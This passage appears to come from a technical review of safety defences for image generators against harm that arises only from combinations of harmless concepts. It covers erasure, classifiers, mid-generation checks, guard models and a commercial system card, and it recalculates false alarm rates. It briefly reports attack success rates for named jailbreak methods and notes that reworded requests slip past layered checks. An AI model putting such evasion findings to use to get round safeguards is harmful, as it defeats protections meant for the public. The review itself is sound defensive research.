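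A provider might combine negative guidance with concept erasure, hoping that one blocks what the other misses. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by applying SLD and SAFREE to a generator retrained with DUO on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that an automatic detector classified as safe.

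| | DUO alone | SLD, words | SLD, learned | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, strong erasure | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| Nudity, medium | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| Nudity, weak | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| Violence, strong erasure | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Violence, medium | 61.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 79.3% | 94.7% |
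| Violence, weak | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 83.3% |

With ordinary words as the negative text, SLD added at most about four points for nudity, and SAFREE made two of the three models worse. Shin and colleagues explain that an erased model no longer responds to the words for the erased concept. In the formula, ε(z, n) is then close to ε(z), so the second bracket is close to zero and subtracting it has little effect. The outcome could be worse with ESD, which the study did not include. According to the formulas, a model that matched ESD's training target exactly would have a reversed bracket for the erased word, so subtracting it would push the picture towards the concept.

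The paper's title is too broad for its results on violence. Negative words more than tripled the share of safe pictures from the weakly erased model and raised it considerably for the moderately erased one. They are ineffective mainly when erasure has already removed the model's response to them.

The remedy is to replace the words with a learned embedding. The researchers collected harmful pictures from the original model, kept the erased model's weights fixed, and searched for the embedding that best helped the erased model predict the noise in those pictures. This took about 15 minutes per model. The learned embedding improved every result in the table, and one learned on the strongly erased model also worked well on the others. The pictures became less similar to the original model's, but this is hard to count as a fault because the prompts asked for harmful pictures.

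### Tests on concept pairs

Of the methods in this section, only the plain negative prompt has a published result on harmful concept pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on SDXL, it raised the defence rate by about 11 points, but much of that gain came from the model drawing less well. The studies of PurifyGen, DTVI, CALM and learned negative embeddings contain no such test, and TwoHamsters did not include these methods.

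These methods' success rates arguably don't measure how well they prevent compositional harm, because their directions come from terms and prompts that are harmful in themselves. None of CALM's 210 harmful terms refers to alcohol, so a prompt for a child with wine may match no category and pass through unchanged.

Defenders of these methods can answer that how narrow the directions are depends on the examples used to learn them. DTVI and CALM both learn from matched pairs, and a pair could differ only in the relation. "A child drinks wine while an adult drinks juice" and "an adult drinks wine while a child drinks juice" contain the same words, so the difference between their embeddings cannot come from the vocabulary. Averaging this difference over many such pairs would give an estimate of r. In a small test, CALM worked about as well with only a quarter of its term pairs, so a new theme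 might not need many examples.

The reply is a good reason to run the experiment, but the result could still go either way. If the text encoder gives the two sentences nearly the same embedding, there is no useful difference to remove. The low overlap between CALM's categories also suggests that a direction learned from underage drinking would do little against drink-driving, and that a provider would need a separate direction for each theme. Testing on concept pairs not used in training would show how well one direction generalises.

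## Classifiers that look at the picture during and after generation

A picture generated from a request for a child drinking wine shows the child, the glass and who is holding it, however the user worded the request. An image classifier can detect these details directly, whereas a prompt filter has to infer them from the words. The classifier still has to recognise that the scene is harmful, and most image classifiers were trained on pictures of nudity, gore or hate symbols, where the harm is visible in one part of the picture.

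### Eight filters on harmful combinations

Zhang and colleagues ran eight filters on harmful pictures that FLUX.1 generated for TwoHamsters, and on far fewer harmless pictures. Two of the filters, Stable Diffusion's built-in one and nsfw-I, look for sexual content. Q16 was trained on data about people's moral judgements, while MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision cover a wider range of unsafe pictures. LLaVA-Guard is a vision-language model that can generate reasons for its verdicts. For comparison, NSFW-T reads only the prompt, and the eighth filter combines NSFW-T with Q16.

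| Filter | Examines | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Picture | 0.00% | nothing flagged | 0% |
| nsfw-I | Picture | 0.60% | 100% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.46% | 99.76% | 0.6% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.74% | 99.59% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.86% | 99.82% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.93% | 99.81% | 1.2% |
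| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% | 96.49% | 35.4% |
| NSFW-T with Q16 | Both | 92.10% | 96.82% | 35.4% |

The two filters for sexual content were useless here, unsurprisingly, since few of the pictures contain anything explicit. The broader image filters did better, but even Q16 missed almost half of the harmful pictures. NSFW-T had by far the highest recall of any single filter. The researchers suggest this is because it was trained on a large amount of explicit and implicit unsafe content. They also point out that a prompt filter cannot help once a picture is circulating without its prompt.

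### False alarms

The last column of the table is arithmetic from the published figures, and the study does not report it. The first step is to find the share of harmless items, h. The filter nsfw-I flagged 0.60% of the harmful pictures and, with a precision of 100%, none of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was 8.43%, so

0.006 · (1 − h) + h = 0.0843

which gives h ≈ 7.9%. A test set of 5,849 harmful and 500 harmless items fits this share, and it also reproduces the published recall, precision, accuracy and F1 of every filter that flagged anything. With recall R and precision P, the false alarm rate is then

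R · (5,849 / 500) · (1/P − 1)

NSFW-T wrongly flags 177 of the 500 harmless items (0.8307 × 11.7 × 0.0364 ≈ 0.354), while Q16 wrongly flags only six. Precision barely reflects this difference because the test has almost 12 harmful items for every harmless one.

On a real service, most requests are harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful and each filter keeps the same recall and false alarm rate, the results would be roughly as follows.

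| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 83 | 3,500 | 2% |
| Q16 | 53 | 119 | 31% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 47 | 99 | 32% |
| NSFW-T with Q16 | 92 | 3,500 | 3% |

The figure for Q16 is uncertain because it depends on only six false alarms. Allowing for sampling error, between about 17% and 49% of Q16's alarms would be correct. The figure for NSFW-T is more reliable, and its false alarm rate is close to the 35.13% that Qi and colleagues found on photo captions.

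*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters at the same false alarm rate. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the text classifier behind NSFW-T caught between 11% and 46% of the unsafe prompts in eight collections about nudity and violence. These harms differ from harmful combinations, so the result does not give the classifier's recall on combinations at that threshold. It does suggest that much of NSFW-T's 83% recall depends on a very low threshold for raising an alarm. A filter that flagged 35% of items at random, matching NSFW-T's false alarm rate, would catch 35% of the harmful ones. NSFW-T's recall is 48 percentage points higher than that, and Q16's is 52 points above its own false alarm rate.

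The results for the combined filter show that the prompt and the picture provide different evidence. NSFW-T missed 990 harmful items, and adding Q16 caught 528 of them (53%) with no extra false alarms. Q16's recall on the whole set was almost the same, so it did no worse on combinations whose wording NSFW-T had accepted. Requiring both filters to flag an item would not fix the problem with NSFW-T, because recall would fall to about 44% and the false alarm rate would be 1.2%, the same as for Q16 alone.

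The harmless half of the test is probably too easy. Its implied size, 500, matches the number of TwoHamsters prompts for pairs that are safe together. If the harmless pictures came from those prompts, the test contained no scene like the harmless family dinner, and Q16's low false alarm rate would not show whether it can distinguish that dinner from underage drinking.

### Training on known and unseen pairs

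These filters may have missed so many combinations simply because they had few examples to learn from. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision on half of the TwoHamsters data, which they split in two ways. The first split was random, so different pictures of the same concept pair could appear in both training and testing. The second, an unseen-pair test, used half of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

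| | Before training | After training, known pairs | After training, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded, recall | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision, recall | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |
| MultiHeaded, F1 | 35.32% | 77.49% | 57.65% |
| MultiHeaded, precision | 99.76% | about 68% (calculated) | about 50% (calculated) |

Training greatly improved recall, even on unseen pairs, where MultiHeaded kept about two-thirds of its gain and PerspectiveVision about three-quarters. The claim in the paper's abstract that all the defences, including these classifiers, "fail against unseen concept combinations" is too strong for a classifier that still flags about 70% of them.

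However, recall also rises if a classifier flags more pictures of every kind. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

For known pairs, precision is 0.7749 × 0.9056 / (1.8112 − 0.7749) ≈ 0.68. For unseen pairs, it is about 0.50, so about half of the pictures that MultiHeaded flagged were harmless. These values cannot come from the mix of pictures in the eight-filter test. Even if MultiHeaded had flagged all 500 harmless pictures there, a recall of 90.56% would have given a precision of 0.91. The tests after training must therefore have contained a larger share of harmless pictures, so their F1 and precision are not comparable with those from before training.

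Whether a precision of 50% is better than guessing depends on that share. TwoHamsters has two single-concept prompts for each harmful combination. If the unseen-pair test kept this ratio, MultiHeaded flagged 68% of the harmful pictures and about 34% of the harmless ones. If harmful and harmless pictures were equally common, it flagged about 68% of each, which is no better than guessing. PerspectiveVision was more precise on known pairs, at about 88%.

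The fall in recall between the two tests, 22 points for MultiHeaded and 15 for PerspectiveVision, suggests that both had partly memorised particular pairs. The remaining 70% may not come from understanding relations either, because a classifier could detect many unseen pairs by recognising a concept they share with pairs in its training data. Of the 51 pairs in TwoHamsters, 31 share a concept with at least one other pair, and a wine bottle appears in four. A classifier trained on images of a car and a wine bottle, which together imply drink-driving, might flag a child with a wine bottle because it has learned to associate the bottle with harm.

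If most of the harmless training pictures show a single concept, the classifier could learn an even simpler shortcut, which is to flag any picture with two prominent concepts from the kinds of subject that TwoHamsters covers. This would work on unseen pairs, but it would also flag harmless pictures such as the family dinner.

A stricter test would keep individual concepts, as well as pairs, out of the training data, and would include harmless scenes that contain both concepts from each harmful pair. Researchers should repeat the test with several splits, because each side has only about 25 pairs, and a few unusually easy or difficult ones could change the result considerably.

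### Checking the half-finished picture

Checking a picture before it is finished saves computing, provided that it already contains enough information.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on the prompt's embedding with a check partway through generation. In the first check, a small network averages the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and grades the prompt for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. *InGuard* then blocks the riskiest prompts, edits the embeddings of moderately risky ones, and leaves the rest unchanged.

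To edit an embedding, the software replaces one token at a time and encodes the prompt again after each replacement. It then measures how much of the new embedding lies outside the subspace of known harmful concepts. If replacing a token moves the prompt unusually far from those concepts, the software treats that token as a likely cause of the harm and blends its embedding with a cleaned version.

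This could suit compositional harm better than testing each token separately. If the list of harmful concepts included "underage drinking", replacing either "child" or "wine" should move the prompt away from that concept. But the software might alter both words when changing one would be enough. The published list has 34 entries, all of them about pornography, gore or the five characters, so nobody has tested this. Even for those subjects, editing the embedding made only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator.

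The second check takes place after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps. By then the latent is still noisy, but the generator's own prediction gives an estimate of the finished one. In flow matching, the noisy latent z is (1 − t) · clean + t · noise and the predicted direction v is noise − clean, so

estimated clean latent = z − t · v

For example, if one number in the latent should end at 4, its noise is −2 and t is 0.5, then z is 1 and v is −6, so the estimate is 1 − 0.5 × (−6) = 4. In practice, v is a prediction, and any error in it is multiplied by t in the estimate. The same error in v therefore affects the estimate less as t falls towards zero.

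A classifier examines this estimate, and the software stops the generation if the classifier finds a risk. Across five recent generators, the classifier's average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 points below that of a classifier that saw the finished picture. On one of them, Z-Image-Turbo, it caught 95.59% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 9.40% of harmless ones. Stopping a request skipped 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps, but the researchers did not measure how much time this saved.

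With all its parts active, InGuard gave a safe result for 97.9% to 98.8% of requests, counting blocked requests as safe, compared with 44% to 57% without protection. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of prompt and image filters. However, this figure excludes requests with a risky prompt that would still have produced a safe picture. The embedding classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests that would have produced a safe picture, and some of those requests would have resulted in an altered picture or none at all.

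Li and colleagues stop generation even earlier by using a signal that classifier-free guidance already produces. Their method, CSTI, compares the network's internal activations H in the runs with and without the prompt, at one layer near the middle of the network:

D = H(z, c) − H(z)

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, the software calculates the mean and root mean square of each channel of D over all locations in the picture. The root mean square measures the signal's strength regardless of sign. The software passes these values to a linear classifier. Each classifier covers one harmful concept on one generator, and needs only 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples.

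To set the threshold, the researchers score 200 other harmless prompts. The software stops a new request if

(1 + number of harmless prompts with at least the same score) / 201 ≤ 0.075

A new prompt is flagged only if at most 14 of the 200 harmless prompts score as high. If future harmless prompts come from the same distribution as these 200, this rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below 7.5% on average. In the experiments, the rate was 4.2% when the classifier used all three steps, but between 10.4% and 15.9% when it used only one. The higher rates suggest that the harmless test prompts differed from those used to set the threshold. A service whose users write in a different style could have the same problem.

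CSTI caught between 92.4% and 95.8% of unsafe prompts on average across five generators, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate on the test prompts. After the researchers adapted it with 200 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, its false alarm rate on prompts of this kind was 5.27% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Stopping at step 15 reduced the time for a request by 61% to 72%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the time fell from 2.67 to 0.79 seconds. But a service saves time only on the requests it stops. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, CSTI would stop about 6 in 100 at a 5% false alarm rate, which would save roughly 4% of the total generation time. Only about 16% of the stopped requests would be harmful, so most of the saving would come from refusing harmless ones.

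The tests covered only nudity and violence. A developer could train a CSTI classifier for underage drinking just as easily, but its features might not capture the relation between the child and the drink. The mean and root mean square don't change when locations in the picture are rearranged, so moving the wine from an adult's hand to a child's would change these features only if the network's activations at individual locations already reflected who was holding it. They may, because earlier layers mix information between locations. InGuard's second classifier receives the whole layout of the estimated picture, which is a better starting point for recognising relations, but it too would need suitable training examples.

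### Repairing part of the picture

In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) try to replace the harmful part of a picture so that the user still gets a result. They normally check the last two denoising steps, because a recognisable picture tends to appear only after 70% to 80% of the process. At each of these steps, a classifier called the auditor labels the unfinished picture as safe, nudity or violence.

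If the auditor finds a problem, the repair proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor produces a map of risk over the picture, and the software selects the highest-scoring 15% of the area.
2. A second image model, trained to fill in missing regions safely, paints five alternatives for that area.
3. The auditor scores each alternative, and the software puts the best acceptable one into the latent and continues generating.

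The score for an alternative is

u = max(0, S − S₀ − 0.01) · [P ≥ τ_P] · [F ≥ τ_F] · B

where S is its safety score and S₀ is the score of the unrepaired picture. P measures visual quality and F measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. B measures how strongly the repair suppresses the harmful content. If no alternative has a score above zero, the software leaves the harmful picture unchanged.

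On test pictures, the auditor correctly labelled 78% of nudity, 89% of violence and 97% of safe pictures, so it wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe ones. These figures measure agreement with labels from another vision-language model, not with people. The published attack success rates show larger reductions on the older generator:

| Generator and attack | Before | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
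| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, MMA | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1, SneakPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1, MMA | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The "before" figures come from an earlier benchmark, so differences between the two sets of tests could explain some of the smaller reductions. Each GuardPaint repair also adds about 7 to 8 seconds per checked step on the older generators and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1.

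In principle, a repair like this could remove harm that arises only when two concepts appear together, because changing either one is enough. Turning the child's wine into juice, for example, would make the picture acceptable while leaving the rest of the scene alone. Repair may even suit compositional harm better than it suits an explicit request for nudity, because most of the picture is worth keeping.

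In its present form, GuardPaint could not replace a child's wine with juice. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes and other harms without localised explicit content would not trigger its auditor, however severe they were. Underage drinking would not trigger it either, since neither the child nor the glass looks like nudity or violence. Forcing the software to repaint the glass would probably not help. The auditor would be likely to give wine and juice similar safety scores, so the software would measure little or no benefit from the change and could keep the wine. The juice might also score worse on matching the prompt, because the user asked for wine.

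A developer would need an auditor that judges the whole scene and then identifies which object to change. If a child at a family dinner has picked up a parent's glass of wine, only that glass should become juice, so a map that marks every glass of wine as risky would not be precise enough. The developer would also have to decide which part of a harmful pair to replace, since turning the child into an adult would remove the harm just as well. This choice is harder for a picture based on a stereotype, because replacing the person could itself be offensive.

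## Guard models that reason about the whole request or picture

A checker has to work out who is drinking what, and whether that matters, before it can turn only the child's wine into juice. Guard models, which are language or vision-language models that judge whether a request or picture breaks a policy, attempt this. An ordinary classifier scores a fixed set of categories that its developers chose before training, whereas a guard model can read a written policy along with the request or picture, describe what the parts mean together, and then give a verdict.

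Suppose the policy forbids pictures of minors drinking alcohol. Given a picture of a family dinner, a guard model might write that two adults have wine and the child has juice, and so accept the picture. If the child were holding the wine, both the description and the decision should change. A provider that wants to allow such pictures in health campaigns can add a sentence to the policy, whereas a classifier would need new training pictures.

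A guard model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of an explanation r followed by a verdict y, given an input x and a policy p, is

P(r, y | x, p) = P(r | x, p) · P(y | r, x, p)

The verdict therefore depends on the explanation the model has already written, so a careful description of the scene can improve the verdict and a mistaken one can make it worse. The explanation may also be a rationalisation of a verdict the model was already likely to give. LLaVA-Guard can give reasons but still missed more than half of the harmful pictures in TwoHamsters, so writing explanations is not enough by itself.

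### Meaning spread over several pictures

Lv and colleagues trained a guard called MiShield to recognise sets of pictures that are harmful only together. To make the data, they had language models write harmful scenarios in seven categories and split each one into clues that are acceptable alone. Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 then drew one picture for each clue. The researchers also relabelled 640 sets of pictures from two existing benchmarks. Three commercial models checked the labels but disagreed on many sets, so human annotators reviewed them too, two for each set. This produced 1,434 harmful sets, and the researchers added the same number of harmless ones. They kept 574 sets for testing.

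For each picture in the training sets, a stronger model wrote an analysis that named three to five entities, then the relations between them and the overall meaning. The researchers compressed each analysis to three sentences and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write a short analysis of this kind followed by a verdict.

The table shows the share of sets that each system flagged. The last two columns give the results when the pictures in each set were merged side by side into one picture.

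| | Harmful, separate | Harmless, separate | Harmful, merged | Harmless, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 45.0% | 3.8% | 40.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | – | – | 16.4% | 3.5% |

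MiShield has the best balance in both tests. Claude Opus 4.6 caught slightly more of the harmful sets but wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. The comparison probably doesn't disadvantage the three commercial models, since they helped check the labels. In another test, the researchers held out whole categories of harm, and MiShield was still right 86.7% of the time. This is stricter than holding out concept pairs, because the themes themselves are unfamiliar.

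It is less clear that the reasoning causes the improvement. Accuracy reportedly falls from 91.1% to 88.0% if the training explanations omit the sentence about entities, and only to 90.1% if they omit the one about relations. However, the paper says this experiment used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, on which the full method scored 87.6%. If that is right, every shortened explanation worked better than the full one. The study also didn't include a model trained on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the data.

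A guard for a text-to-image model receives one picture, so the merged test, which combines each set of pictures into a collage, is the closest to its task. MiShield missed 30% of the harmful sets in that test, compared with 8% when it received the pictures separately. Some of the extra misses may be due to the collage layout, which was not in its training data. In a collage, the viewer also has to infer that the objects in one panel belong to the person in the next, whereas a single scene can show the child holding the glass. MiShield might therefore do better on generated scenes than on collages, but this study doesn't test it on them.

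### Finding what triggers the harm

In *ThinkingGuard*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the TwoHamsters team) study a different input, a person's question with a photograph. In one example, someone asks how to get rid of flying insects, and the photograph shows an insecticide in a kitchen with an open flame. The question and the kitchen are both ordinary, but the spray could catch fire. The insecticide is the "key element" because the question is about it, and the flame is the "trigger element".

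The researchers made 2,800 harmful examples of this kind, across nine categories. For each one, they made a harmless example with the same question and key element but a different trigger. The full set, TriggerBench, has 3,864 examples for training and 1,736 for testing.

This is close to the training data that earlier defences lacked, because a pair could show wine with a child and wine with an adult. But replacing the trigger removes it from the picture, so a guard could still learn that children and wine never belong together. The pairs suggested for Latent Guard would avoid this because they change only who has the wine.

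ThinkingGuard writes its analysis in five steps: the user's intent, the important objects, their attributes, the risky relations between them, and an overall judgement. To find good analyses for training, the software explored a tree of possible texts. A language model scored each step on whether it identified the right elements, followed from the earlier steps and matched the picture. The software dropped steps with low scores and gave every other step a value:

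Q(step) = its own score, if no step follows it; otherwise the highest Q among the steps that follow

If two continuations of a step score 0.9 and 0.2, the step receives the higher score, 0.9. Averaging them would give 0.55, which might lead the software to abandon a good line of reasoning.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a better text more likely relative to a worse one. Two-thirds of the training pairs consisted of whole analyses, and the rest covered only the critical step, where the guard must connect the key element with the trigger. The critical-step pairs came only from harmful examples, which may have made the guard more likely to flag inputs as harmful.

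The paper's main results give recall and F1 but no false alarm rate. Since half of the examples in TriggerBench are harmless, the missing rate follows from the other two. With recall R and false alarm rate f,

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f), so f = 2R / F1 − R − 1

For ThinkingGuard, this is 2 × 0.866 / 0.764 − 0.866 − 1 ≈ 0.40. The table gives the average of this calculation over the nine categories, and the time for one check.

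| | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate (calculated) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingGuard | 86.6% | 76.4% | about 40% | 3.5 |
| ShieldVLM | 74.4% | 63.4% | about 59% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 64.2% | about 23% | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 67.6% | about 11% | 17.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 28.2% | 36.1% | about 13% | 2.4 |

ThinkingGuard has the highest F1, but it separates harmful from harmless examples no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its recall is about 47 points above its false alarm rate, compared with about 48 points for Claude. The two models mainly differ in how readily they flag an example. The false alarm rates are high partly because the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, so the rates would be lower on everyday requests.

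On MSSBench, an older test that was not part of its training, ThinkingGuard caught only 56.7% of harmful cases. Its overall accuracy was 71.8% on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which implies that it accepted about 87% of the harmless ones (2 × 0.718 − 0.567) and flagged the other 13%.

One experiment gives some support for having the guard write an analysis before its verdict. When the guard gave its verdict directly, recall across several tests of hidden risks fell from 74.9% to 50.5%. Accuracy fell much less, from 78.4% to 75.3%, so the analysis probably led the guard to flag both harmful and harmless cases more often.

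ThinkingGuard's results carry over only in part to image generators. The input format fits, since a provider could give the guard a prompt and the finished picture. But in TriggerBench, the text and the photograph each supply a different part of the danger, and the harm comes from acting on an answer. A prompt and the picture it produced describe the same scene, so the guard has to find the whole harmful combination within one picture.

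### Combining text and picture before generation

Neither of these guards prevents anything until another part of the system acts on its verdict. *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) links detection directly to a repair, for generators that make a video from a picture and a text prompt. It compares the combined input with a fixed list of 200 unsafe concepts, and does not read a policy or write an explanation. It is therefore closer to Latent Guard than to a reasoning guard, although it checks the two inputs together.

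CLIP first turns the picture and the text into embeddings. Two attention layers let each embedding take in information from the other, which gives h₁ for the picture and h₂ for the text. A small network then assigns the weights ω₁ and ω₂, and the software combines the two:

h = W · [ω₁h₁ ; ω₂h₂]

Here the semicolon joins the two lists of numbers end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The weights allow a dangerous picture to count fully even when its text is bland. The software compares h with every concept on the list and acts if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

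The repair uses the 15 concepts with the highest scores. For each token in the prompt, the software measures how much of its embedding lies outside the subspace of those concepts. If that amount is below 98% of the average for the other tokens, the software removes the part of the embedding inside the subspace. It does this only for the first 13 denoising steps. An image editor also changes the starting picture to remove the most likely concept.

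A language model wrote 40 training examples for each concept, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the pictures. The detector was 97.6% accurate on test examples from this set and 96.0% accurate on a second set made from other prompts. A detector that reads only text scored exactly 50% when the only danger was in the picture, which suggests that half of the test pairs are harmless. If so, the 97.6% accuracy means that at most 4.8% of the harmless pairs caused false alarms, by the same calculation as for Latent Guard. The rate may be higher on ordinary requests, because the harmless prompts have the same cheerful tone as Latent Guard's.

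In a test with 100 harmful inputs, the share of harmful videos fell from 90% to 10%. Editing only the picture reduced the share to 62%. Removing random concepts from an unsuitable list reduced it to between 60% and 68%, so part of the benefit comes from changing the input in any way. Another vision-language model judged the videos. Ma and colleagues give no running time.

The ConceptGuard paper motivates its method with harm that emerges when text and picture each look harmless, but none of its tests contains such a case. Every harmful input includes an openly unsafe text, an openly unsafe picture, or both. "Drunk driving" is on the list of concepts, but the instructions for writing examples required the prompt to include the concept's name. ConceptGuard's accuracy therefore shows that it can find an explicit danger in either input, but is not direct evidence that it can detect a harmful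 combination of harmless concepts, such as a child with a glass of wine.

### Generators that understand language

Newer generators could in principle do some of this reasoning themselves. When OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, it said the generator could draw on all of the chat model's knowledge. That knowledge presumably includes the fact that children should not drink wine.

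Zhang and colleagues tested whether such knowledge leads generators to avoid harmful combinations. They used OpenAI's GPT-image-2 through its API and ran Qwen-Image and Step1x locally. Each model received 510 requests of each kind it supports: text prompts, requests to merge two acceptable pictures, and requests to add one concept to a picture of the other. The table gives the conditional defence rate (CMDR), with the rendering rate (UAR) in brackets.

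| | Text alone | Two pictures merged | One picture edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | 4.22% (87.75%) | 22.76% (86.48%) | 26.90% (41.19%) |
| Qwen-Image | 7.47% (82.73%) | 24.72% (53.92%) | 29.94% (41.41%) |
| Step1x | 5.22% (85.71%) | not supported | 28.42% (47.61%) |

When given only text, all three models nearly always conveyed the harmful meaning if they drew both concepts, so understanding language did not make them avoid it. They avoided it more often when merging or editing images, but this may not reflect any judgement about safety, because a request to add wine to a picture of a child may not specify who has the wine. The two models without a commercial provider's safeguards also improved by about as much as GPT-image-2 did.

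CMDR is a poor measure of refusals, because a refused request yields no picture to count. By the published formulas, refusals should raise the overall defence rate (MDR), which was 15.95% for GPT-image-2 from text. The study doesn't report how many requests GPT-image-2 refused. The test had 500 harmless prompts for each kind of request, so every success rate on them should be a multiple of 0.2%. This is true for Qwen-Image and Step1x but not for GPT-image-2, whose rates were 98.19%, 96.53% and 81.52%. The researchers may have left out requests that returned no picture. If they did the same with harmful requests, the MDR would not reflect refusals either.

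### Safeguards in a commercial service

OpenAI's published tests cover the full service as well as the generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes some checks beyond the language-model checks covered earlier. One classifier looks for unacceptable uploaded pictures, and another check examines an uploaded picture together with the prompt to find harmful edits. After generation, OpenAI reviews conversations for signs of repeated misuse in biology. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its video model, Sora 2, with added checks on audio transcripts and written descriptions of the finished scene. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

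OpenAI tested the 2.5 service with prompts it wrote to try to produce forbidden pictures. The table shows the results for the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model. The last column is the number of blocked requests divided by the sum of blocked requests and unsafe pictures shown. This calculation treats every block as correct.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share blocked (calculated) |
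|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The previous version's overall rate of unsafe pictures was 1.64%, and OpenAI found no statistically significant improvement on this measure. The weakest result is for wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offences. The percentages are consistent with a test of 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 unsafe pictures shown. This category may be the closest to compositional harm, because whether a picture shows an offence often depends on who is doing what. The card has no separate result for harmful combinations.

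OpenAI's figure of 1.64% for the previous version is hard to reconcile with the TwoHamsters test of the same generation of model, in which about 84% of text prompts produced the harmful picture. Different prompts explain some of the gap, because three-quarters of OpenAI's adversarial prompts ended in a safe picture. Each team also used its own definition of harm, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of the TwoHamsters pairs. Requests through the programming interface may also skip some of ChatGPT's checks. Running the TwoHamsters prompts through the full service and judging the pictures under OpenAI's policy would show which explanation matters most.

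The card does not report the over-refusal rate, the false alarm rate of the whole service. All the prompts in its main test were meant to be harmful, so a service that refused everything would have scored perfectly on preventing unsafe pictures. Layered checks can also miss a request when it is reworded. In a January 2026 study of political images, image generators blocked every plainly worded request but often accepted disguised ones.

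### Is reasoning worth its cost?

The proof about additive scores is a good reason to use a guard that considers relations between concepts, since no list of separate risk scores can capture them. The results with merged pictures also support using such a guard. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, caught 58.5% of the harmful sets, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 16.4%. GPT-5.4 also raised more false alarms, but the increase was far too small to explain the difference.

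A provider can also change a written policy on the day a new meme appears. There is less evidence for this advantage, because the main experiments with MiShield and ThinkingGuard each use a fixed set of harms. They don't show how reliably a guard follows a policy that changes.

Guard models that reason are slower than small classifiers. ThinkingGuard takes 3.5 seconds and about 352 tokens per check, whereas Latent Guard compared a prompt with 578 concepts in about a millisecond. A service that makes a million pictures a day would need about 40 copies of ThinkingGuard running continuously, if each copy handled one picture at a time. Processing several pictures together would reduce this number, but checking both the prompt and the picture would increase it. Users also have to wait longer, because the service cannot show a picture until the check is complete.

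False alarms are probably the more serious drawback. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and that MiShield has the same error rates on generated pictures as on separate ones. It would catch 92 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 970 harmless ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be right. For GPT-5.4, the share would be about 11%. Real traffic contains many plainly harmless pictures, which should improve these figures, but even a false alarm rate of 2% would wrongly block about 200 harmless requests.

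A provider could save time and reduce false alarms by running a fast filter first and sending only flagged requests to the guard. With NSFW-T as the prompt filter, the guard would check slightly more than a third of all requests. If the two systems' errors were independent, about 18% of the final alarms would be correct, but the pair would catch only 76 of the 100 harmful requests. The guard would never check combinations that the filter missed.

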